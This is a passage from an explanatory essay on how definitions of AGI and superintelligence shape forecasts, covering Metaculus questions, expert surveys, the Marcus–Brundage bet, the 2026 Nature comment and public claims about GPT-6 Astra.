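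Mathematics is also unusually suitable for training AI. A program can mark millions of attempts without human help, and a model can learn from the ones that succeed. Negotiating a treaty or raising a child gives slower and less certain feedback. Superhuman ability in mathematics therefore suggests that similar progress is possible in fields where work can be marked quickly and reliably, such as parts of programming, but it is much weaker evidence about other fields. Epoch AI also cautions that Erdős's problems don't represent all of mathematics.

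A system can be superhuman on average and still have a serious weakness. KataGo plays Go better than any person, but Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for KataGo's mistakes (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using a strategy that a good amateur could copy to beat it. A judge who requires a great lead in every domain should therefore look for such weaknesses as well as measure average performance.

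Superhuman ability at AI research would have wider consequences than superhuman ability at chess, because a system could use it to improve its other abilities. That would be a reason to expect superintelligence later, but a judge would still need to test those other abilities once they had improved.

### Whether "super" only means better equipped

Some critics think the word "superintelligence" is misleading. People who use it point out that nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second while computer chips run through billions of cycles, and that machines can store more and copy themselves. The critics respond that none of this is a new way of thinking, and they expect such systems to make familiar kinds of mistakes, only faster and on a larger scale. They also argue that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so no intelligent answer could be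 permanently beyond human understanding.

The objection is strongest against quality superintelligence, since nobody has shown that there is another step like the one from chimpanzees to people. It is weak against Bostrom's definition as a whole, because that definition concerns performance, and better equipment can let people achieve things they otherwise never would.

A system that remembered all of medicine could search it for connections that people miss because few have read all the relevant papers. In 1986, for example, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while another described related problems in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers. Hardly anyone read both sets, but Swanson had, and he needed no new way of thinking to connect them. He suggested fish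 oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported the idea.

A developer that has trained one capable system can also run a thousand copies of it, given enough computers, whereas a hospital that needs a thousand more surgeons has to train a thousand people.

The benefits of speed depend on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them spent on analysis and four on waiting for experiments and patients. A system that thinks a thousand times faster would cut the six years to about two days, but the project would still take four years. In mathematics, where there is little to wait for, the work could go nearly a thousand times faster.

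Understanding a result can take an impractical amount of time, even if the critics are right that people could understand any result eventually. Someone who spent two seconds on each line of the 1.2-million-line Lean proof would need about 17 working weeks to read it once, and far longer to understand it. Mathematicians also have a readable 18-page version of that proof. If a system produced thousands of proofs that long without short versions, people would have to rely on Lean to check which were correct.

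## Writing the criteria into a forecasting question

A forecasting question turns a definition into an event that either happens by a date or doesn't. "When will AI be as good as a lawyer?" is too vague because it doesn't specify which lawyers, what work, or who decides. On the invented contract test, a lawyer at the 90th percentile scored 86, so a question writer could ask, "Before the end of 2028, will an independent tester report that a single AI system scored at least 86 on this test, in two hours, without a search engine?" The written conditions for a yes or a no are the *resolution criteria*, and a question *resolves* when somebody applies them.

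The new question is easier to settle but covers much less, since a system could score 86 and still be useless in court. Writers who want to ask about general intelligence therefore choose a few very different tests and hope that only a general system could pass them all. Some ideas are hard to turn into tests this way. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible topics for forecasters, separates questions that would suit a tournament from those that nobody could settle with reasonable effort, and calls the boundary fairly arbitrary.

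### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

The best-known attempt dates from January 2020. It began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the title later changed from "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI". A single system has to do four things:

1. pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
2. score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas;
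3. reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The question describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person. This overstates how easy they are, since by definition three quarters of students score below the 75th percentile.

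The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, ended after 2019 without anyone winning the silver medal, so testers now have to decide what would have won it. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the item as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute test, but most of those interrogators only made small talk. An informed judge could expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something its rules forbid. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the silver prize the hardest of the four items because it is the only adversarial one. I would count it as unmet.

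A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Here "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 scored 89.7% on the original schemas, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a larger set. Current models could very probably score above 90%, though developers have mostly stopped reporting the result.

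GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above 600, the question's figure for the 75th percentile in 2016. Current models can surely reach the required score. But the question also requires that a model's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders can't check this, and the training data of a model trained on much of the internet probably contained more.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for learning programs because the player must make many correct moves before earning any points. Specialised programs have done well at it, but typically after billions of frames of play, and 100 hours at 60 frames a second is only 21.6 million frames. A general model might now do better. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast used GPT-6 Astra to complete a much more complex 3D puzzle game. However,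 the game was paused while the model chose its next action, and the model received its character's position as well as screenshots. The Metaculus question allows only visual input. The question also doesn't specify whether a model that was trained on walkthroughs of this 1980s game counts as having learned it from the screen.

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four items as met, all but the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. Even if he was right about each, these are three different models, and the question requires one "unified" system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. The Turing test and the Atari game are still unmet, and somebody would also have to run all four tests on the same model before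 the question could resolve yes.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved later and then earlier. In December 2024 it was 14 October 2026, which has since passed. By July 2026 it was August 2028, and in late October 2026 it was 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the forecast running from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029.

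The start of that range was already in the past. Some forecasters may have neglected to update, but the rules could also explain it, because the question resolves to the day developers publicly described the successful system, even if the judges decide later. A forecaster who thinks GPT-6 Astra could pass all four tests might therefore reasonably give some probability to early September 2026.

### Metaculus's "first general AI system"

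A harder question followed in August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its criteria for a parallel market, in which people bet with play money. A single unified system must:

1. pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio;
2. control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
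3. average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
4. solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

No published Turing test comes close to meeting the first item's requirements. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted fifteen minutes. Metaculus's administrators must also judge whether a test is well designed. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the question, later wrote a more careful one about the Turing test alone. There, the judges and human players must all be experts on AI and its typical failures, and the AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human players. With five human players, the AI would pass if at least half of the judges rated it more human than at least one of them.

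No developer appears to have shown a robot building the Ferrari, so that item also blocks a yes.

The exam item is harder than it looks. OpenAI's o1 averaged over 90% on MMLU in 2024, but Aryo Gema and colleagues found faults that year in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A virologist who answered every sound question correctly and matched the answer key on half of the faulty ones would score 43 + 28.5 = 71.5%, below the required 75%. Metaculus has a separate question on MMLU, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), which was still open in November 2025.

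Current models can probably program well enough to meet the APPS item, but developers now report results on other tests. A separate Metaculus question, opened in 2022, covers the easiest APPS problems. It was due to resolve at the end of 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026.

The question can also resolve yes without a demonstration, through either a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts he chooses. The developers' statement has to be about these four criteria, so a company can't settle the question just by calling its model AGI. But a developer with a commercial interest could make that claim before anyone else had checked it.

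In late October 2026 the median for this question was 8 November 2030, compared with October 2032 in July. Another question on the same site asks how long after weak AGI superintelligence will arrive, and its median was 28 months. Counting 28 months from September 2027 gives January 2030, so superintelligence would arrive ten months before the first general AI system. Adding medians like this is crude, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for the other. Still, the mismatch suggests that some forecasters are predicting when their own idea of AGI will arrive, not when a system will meet the question's criteria, which involve a robot and a model car.

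### A panel, a survey and a wager

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question resolves when most of the institute's panel agree that such a system exists. Because the criterion doesn't depend on a fixed test, such as an Atari game, it can't go out of date, and a narrow system can't meet it. But requiring success in every occupation makes the standard hard to meet. If there were 200 such occupations and a system had an independent 99% chance of meeting the standard in each, it would meet it in all of them only 13% of the time.

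The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, put the median year at 2050. Superforecasters put it at 2047 on the same assumption. The experts' two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so a median that allowed for AGI not arriving this century would be later.

A panel also makes the forecast partly about other people's opinions. In a 2022 tournament, the same institute asked when Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, so the answer depended on one person's opinion.

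AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical tasks but excludes jobs for which being human is a qualification, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents estimate when this will be possible, whether or not anybody does it, assuming nothing seriously disrupts science. The median estimate was 2047 in the October 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has since given 2042.

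Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made a bet instead. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists;
2. answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
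3. write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
7. write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write screenplays worthy of an Oscar;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

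Almost no one alive could do any of tasks 7 to 9, but Brundage needs at least one of them to win because the other seven aren't enough. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. But the bet is easier than the Metaculus questions in one respect, because it refers to "AI systems" in the plural, so one program could write the screenplay and another the code.

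Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He has a stake in the outcome, and the judges will make the final decision.

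| Definition | Abilities required | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Short Turing test, pronouns, school mathematics, one Atari game | About 1,800 users of the site | October 2026 | 2027 (2028 in July) |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Two-hour Turing test, robotic assembly, exams, programming | About 1,900 users of the site | October 2026 | 2030 (2032 in July) |
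| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Every mainly non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | Panel of experts; superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2050; 2047 (if before 2100) |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than workers | 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 (since then, 2042) |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks, at least one at prize-winning level | 54 users of Metaculus | January 2025 | None (17% by the end of 2027) |

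### One event, two wordings

AI Impacts has direct evidence of how much a question's wording affects forecasts. It asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task, and others when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Because occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

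| Survey | Median for every task | Median for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates for occupations were 69 to 104 years later. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so a difference between the two groups of researchers can't plausibly explain the gap. The occupation dates may be later because that version first asks people to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver, which may bring obstacles to mind. Respondents also gave earlier dates when asked for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance than when asked for its chance by a given year.

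These results show what researchers expected at the time, and the 2116 estimate is too old to use as a current forecast. But the gap appeared in all three surveys, which makes it one of the better-supported findings on this subject.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The medians in the large table run from 2027 to 2050, a spread of 23 years. A change of wording alone produced three times that in 2023, so definitions could in principle account for all of it. To find out how much they do account for, the same people would have to answer all the questions at the same time, and they haven't. Some comparisons do hold part of the situation constant:

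| What differs | What stays the same | Dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Website and month | 2027 and 2030 (Metaculus's two questions) | 3 years |
| Forecasters | Criteria and season | 2032 (Metaculus) and 2036 (Manifold) | 4 years |
| Forecasters | Definition and survey | 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) | 3 years |
| Month | Criteria and website | 2032 (July 2026) and 2030 (October 2026) | 2 years |
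| Year of survey | AI Impacts' wording about tasks | 2060 (2022) and 2047 (2023) | 13 years |

In the second row, the Metaculus median is from March 2026, as preserved by Longterm Wiki, and the Manifold figure is from April. Part of the gap between them arises because Manifold displays an average, and a small chance of a date near 2100 makes an average later without much affecting a median.

The order of the dates is also evidence that definitions aren't the whole explanation. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than any worker would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and could also build the Ferrari. So if everyone agreed about the future, AI Impacts' date would have to be the latest, but it is 2042, eight years before the date from the institute's experts. Some of the difference may come from the phrase "human workers", which a respondent could take to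 mean ordinary workers rather than those at the 90th percentile. The rest must come from who answered, when they answered and how the question led them to think about it.

Groups of forecasters also differ in their past accuracy. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This is only a modest reason to give less weight to the later dates, since a group can underestimate progress over the next 18 months and still be right about 2050.

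A claim such as "experts have brought AGI forward by 20 years" therefore means little if it compares two rows of the large table. Changes in the answer to a single question are more informative, though they can also be erratic. The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, then rose to 2032 and fell back to 2030.

### How questions go wrong

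A narrow system can meet a criterion that was supposed to require a general one. The designers of the Winograd schemas wanted to defeat programs that relied on word statistics, but OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that such statistics were far more successful than expected. Requiring one unified system only partly helps, because a developer could train a single model on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it would pass those tests without being good at anything else. Defenders of the question reply that a model able to do such different things would probably be fairly general. Their reply is more convincing if the developer didn't prepare the model for the tests.

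The opposite fault is an odd item that delays the answer past the event the question is meant to forecast. If a system did all office work in 2029 but robots couldn't assemble the Ferrari until 2035, the question would resolve to 2035. The Atari game may already be delaying the easier question, because no company earns money by teaching its best model to play it. But removing every such item can set the bar too low. A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its creator wouldn't feel comfortable calling the system that meets the criteria AGI.

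Tests also disappear, as the Loebner Prize did, or lose their value, as MMLU did. Epoch AI replaced FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, so a question about "90% on Tier 4" would have needed a rule about which version counted.

Judges can disagree even about simple criteria. In 2016 AI Impacts asked when AI could outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. Four years later DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human baseline on 57 games. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought this probably met the criteria, but first had to consider whether the baseline represented professional testers, whether 57 games were "all" of them, and what counted as game-specific knowledge. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader thought only the 2025 contest counted, while another would have accepted an earlier one if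 the model hadn't seen the problems.

When a question leaves the decision to experts, people can still disagree about the experts' judgment. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. The judges of the Marcus and Brundage bet have broad discretion, which is sensible when a task involves a film with an ambiguous ending. But readers of the bet's announcement pointed out that it doesn't say how often a system must succeed. Fifty legal briefs in a row without invented cases would be much stronger evidence than one, which could be a fluke.

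### A checklist for a sound question

1. Does it require one system, or may several systems share the work?
2. Does it name the humans to beat and give their measured score?
3. Would failing any single item really change your mind about the system? If not, remove the item.
4. Who will run the tests, and will they still have a reason to do so in five years?
5. Which version of each test counts, and what replaces a test that turns out to be faulty?
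6. How many attempts does the system get, and how many must succeed?
7. Who decides doubtful cases, what do they gain from either answer, and what happens if they disagree?
8. Does the answer take its date from the achievement, the announcement or the ruling, and can forecasters answer "never"?
9. Do an optimist and a sceptic give the same answer when they apply the criteria to today's best system?

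## Judging a public claim that AGI has arrived

Two public claims from 2026 depend on most of the choices described so far. In February, four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that large language models already have human-level intelligence. In September, OpenAI's president suggested that people might one day look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first AGI.

### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks wrote *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* as an invited comment, not a research paper. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) Daily Nous quotes much of it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* The comment starts from a common informal definition, that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, so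 they reason from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

They point out that we judge other people's intelligence only from what they say and do, and think we should judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California San Diego, describes three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. The four say that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that the third can't be necessary because hardly any human reaches it.

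They also answer a series of objections:

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Language models have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it |
| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that only answered questions, but answered them accurately, would still be intelligent |
| They have no world model | A world model is only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different |
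| They state falsehoods confidently | So do people, who have false memories and biases |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed one |

In their answer about data, the four reject Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning, which is consistent with their defining intelligence by what a system can do. Their answer about world models creates a problem for them, because even Opus 5.5, which came out months after the comment, got only half of the what-if questions in the PhysVista tests right. By the comment's own standard, Opus 5.5's world model of physical scenes is patchy.

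Readers of Daily Nous criticized the other answers. Daniel Story noticed that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it biased to require human abilities that involve movement. Will Conner thought the answer about goals was far too brief. Some experts think general intelligence includes forming new goals when circumstances change, and the comment assumes they are wrong when it gives the example of the oracle.

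### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. He imagines a machine that looks up a stored reply to everything anyone could type, and so gives good answers without being intelligent. Nobody could build it, because there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of only 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that the example still shows that giving good answers is different from being intelligent. He also thinks the source of the answers matters, because we already know that people think and so can infer more from a person's good answers than from the same answers given by a computer.

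This is a good argument against defining intelligence as behaviour, but a weaker one against using behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because real models are far too small to have stored a reply to everything. When a model answers a question unlike anything in its training data, it must be doing something other than looking up the answer.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that training to predict the next piece of text is enough to explain what language models do. To establish AGI, on this view, someone would have to show behaviour that such training can't fully explain. But knowing how engineers trained a model doesn't tell us what it learned. The small model trained to predict Othello moves, for example, turned out to contain a representation of the board. People would also fail Vannacci's test if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely.

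Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an expanded version of their reply in *Nature*, that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including new ones, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, language models and people often agreed on how reliable news sources were. When the evidence was mixed, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This supports the claim that models judge sources differently, but it is also a difference in behaviour, which the researchers found through the kind of further behavioural testing that the *Nature* comment recommends.

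Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. Productivity depends on how quickly firms adopt a technology as well as on what it can do, so the estimate is weak evidence about AI's abilities.

*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a different criticism. Engineers design language models to produce text that seems intelligent, so treating that text as proof of intelligence is circular. This is a serious problem for the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 passed largely by imitating a particular kind of person. The criticism is weaker when the test is an unsolved mathematical problem, because proving a theorem requires a valid argument, not just text that sounds like a mathematician wrote it.

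Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that the comment redefines AGI, which they say originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. That fits Goertzel and Pennachin's definition but not Gubrud's earlier one, so the term never had a single original meaning.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, objects instead to the question, because human-level intelligence is a bundle of related abilities and the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. That seems right. The comment makes a reasonable case that language models are general in a way that a chess program isn't. But its title is about *human-level* intelligence, and most of its evidence comes from mathematics, language, science and other work that a model can do in text. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories and on visual reasoning. One reader of Daily Nous compared such gaps to neurological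 conditions like severe amnesia, which don't stop a person from being generally intelligent, but a person with severe amnesia still doesn't have a typical adult's memory.

### What OpenAI and Nvidia said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether this model met the definition. He predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Diario TI reports that in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, he acknowledged that definitions differ and that OpenAI had once expected a moment when people would generally agree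 that AGI had arrived, which had not come.

OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its written launch materials, according to Business Standard. It claimed the best results so far in areas such as computer use, software engineering and science. It also warned that it had run its tests in research settings or through its developer interface, so the model might behave differently in ChatGPT. A headline that OpenAI has announced AGI therefore goes further than the company did in writing.

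Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious and posted on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that he deleted a post saying OpenAI had trained the model on 300,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, then gave the number as 100,000. Expansión points out that he offered no definition of AGI or further evidence. He had also said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, and if he was right then, GPT-6 Astra can't have been the first AGI.

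Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and "an irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast. Information Age reports that he nevertheless thought AGI was "sort of" here, or close, and thought declaring its arrival would have no significance.

### Marcus, Forrester and the AGI Society

Gary Marcus accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question by "corporate fiat". But his first reaction to GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that it looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated when GPT-6 Astra built some. He still thinks it falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, because progress in areas such as programming doesn't show that it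 has the full range of abilities. He also judges it by the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

The research firm Forrester concluded the opposite, that AGI is here but "just barely competent". In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools.

- *Tool-building:* Forrester considers this met, because the model wrote its own code libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3.
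- *Learning:* this is barely met, because what the model learns disappears at the end of the session.
- *Collaboration:* this is the weakest of the three. Models can ask questions to clarify a goal, but they do so unreliably and don't adapt to a colleague over months.

Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria a year before the model came out. But it says that GPT-6 Astra is just over the threshold for only two of the three criteria. A system can also reach Forrester's first stage, "competent AGI", while working only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Such a system would be considered narrow under most other definitions.

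The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. According to Diario TI, the society separated direct tests of the model from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable tests. This prevents the common mistakes of crediting a model with another model's results and treating an untested ability as a missing one.

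Two Australian academics were also sceptical. Toby Walsh told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson said that nobody could judge the claim without a stable definition of AGI and a stable way to measure it. A judge can partly avoid her objection by choosing one definition and asking only whether the model meets it.

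### GPT-6 Astra against each criterion

In this table, "untested" means that nobody appears to have published a suitable test, and "not met" means that there is evidence of failure.

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CHC-based list, full marks in all ten domains | Untested | No published scores for the whole list |
| Counting objects in pictures, one ability on that list | Not met | 27.5%, with three attempts per question, where people scored 100% |
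| DeepMind's list, at least the median adult on all ten faculties | Untested | No published comparison with a representative sample |
| Efficient learning of new games | Met with OpenAI's memory settings | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but 62.7% on the standard harness |
| Efficient learning of any skill a human can acquire | Untested | The games have fixed rules and goals |
| OpenAI's charter, most economically valuable work | Untested | No comparison with workers across most kinds of work |
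| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Untested | No report of all four tests on this model |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Untested | No report of the long Turing test or the robot assembly |
| Forecasting Research Institute, every mainly non-physical occupation | Untested | No comparison with professionals in every occupation |
| Bet between Marcus and Brundage | Not met, according to Marcus | He knew of no AI that had done any of the ten tasks by 3 September |

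Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks, so a system that can't count objects in a picture doesn't meet their definition, even if it fails in only one row of the ten. The evidence of a failure at counting isn't conclusive, because the questions came from *HumanSightBench*, which is deliberately hard for models. Copying GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage into GPT-6 Astra's profile would be even less justified. The newer model may well have the same weakness, but somebody should test it.

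The published results on avoiding false statements are hard to interpret. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Artificial Analysis measured 51%, down from 92%. Both found a large improvement, but their rates differ so much that the choice of test clearly matters. Neither result comes with a human score for comparison.

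OpenAI's own definition of AGI also requires autonomy, and according to Business Standard, GPT-6 Astra has made more progress on that than any earlier OpenAI model. The model scored 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0* and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that score includes credit for unfinished tasks, it could be much higher than the share of tasks the model completed. In June, Opus 4.8's partial score on the benchmark was more than double its full-completion score. GPT-6 Astra also scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating business workflows.

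These scores don't measure the share of the economy's work that a model can do, and a score of 41.4% would be above the human average if people averaged 30%. In an independent test on workplace tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra well below the position GPT-5.6 Sol had held, Live Science reports. A model's rank can fall because competitors improve, but a model that had just become better than most workers at most jobs would probably not fall in a ranking like this.

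OpenAI's draft for journalists also gave a different ARC-AGI-3 score (98.6%) from the published launch page (99.9%). Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under slightly different conditions and reporting the best result. A simpler explanation may be that OpenAI switched from one run to another, since both scores appear in ARC Prize's results at different levels of reasoning effort. The change has little bearing on whether the model is AGI, but it is a reason to ask how many runs a company did before publishing a score.

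### What depends on the label

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once made a lot of money depend on the meaning of "AGI". The journalist Jeremy Kahn cites reports that the contract defined it as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. This is a flawed test of ability because, if it counted total profit, a model that earned $10 billion a year would pass after ten years without improving.

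In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms for their partnership. OpenAI could still declare that it had built AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft's rights to the models and products would continue until 2032 either way. The terms therefore gave OpenAI a financial reason to want early verification and Microsoft a reason to want it delayed.

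Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in April 2026. According to their announcement, Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, though it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technology's progress. A finding that GPT-6 Astra was AGI would therefore not stop the payments. This may help to explain why Brockman could talk about an "AGI era" in a briefing without a formal declaration or a panel.

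Other incentives remain. Walsh thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and at the time of the launch the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nvidia sells the chips, so Huang benefits if people believe that enough of them can produce AGI. Companies also have reasons to avoid the label. The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, according to its summary, and a company that formally claimed to have built AGI would come close to saying that its product fits that description. OpenAI also has a reason to doubt other companies' claims, because its charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI first.

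Critics have interests as well. Marcus has money and a reputation at stake, and Forrester invites readers of its verdict to book a consultation. These interests are good reasons to check a claim carefully, but they don't show that it is false.

### Whether sceptics move the goalposts

Forrester says that sceptics keep redefining AGI until it means superintelligence. Its main example is Marcus, who helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but responded to GPT-6 Astra by citing the ten tasks from his bet. The dates don't fit this charge well, because forecasters were already giving odds on the bet in January 2025, months before that definition came out, so Marcus didn't invent harder tasks after seeing the new model. Forrester is right that some of the tasks demand more than most definitions of AGI. But judging GPT-6 Astra by the definition wouldn't establish that it is AGI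 either, because nobody has published its scores.

The charge is more plausible over a longer period. Chess, the Turing test and the Winograd schemas each seemed to require real intelligence, and each time a machine succeeded, critics said the test had not been good enough. Sceptics reply that the critics were right. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. Programs made progress on Winograd schemas through word statistics, and a change of prompt halved GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues more broadly that better benchmark scores can't show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence if the benchmarks don't test all of them.

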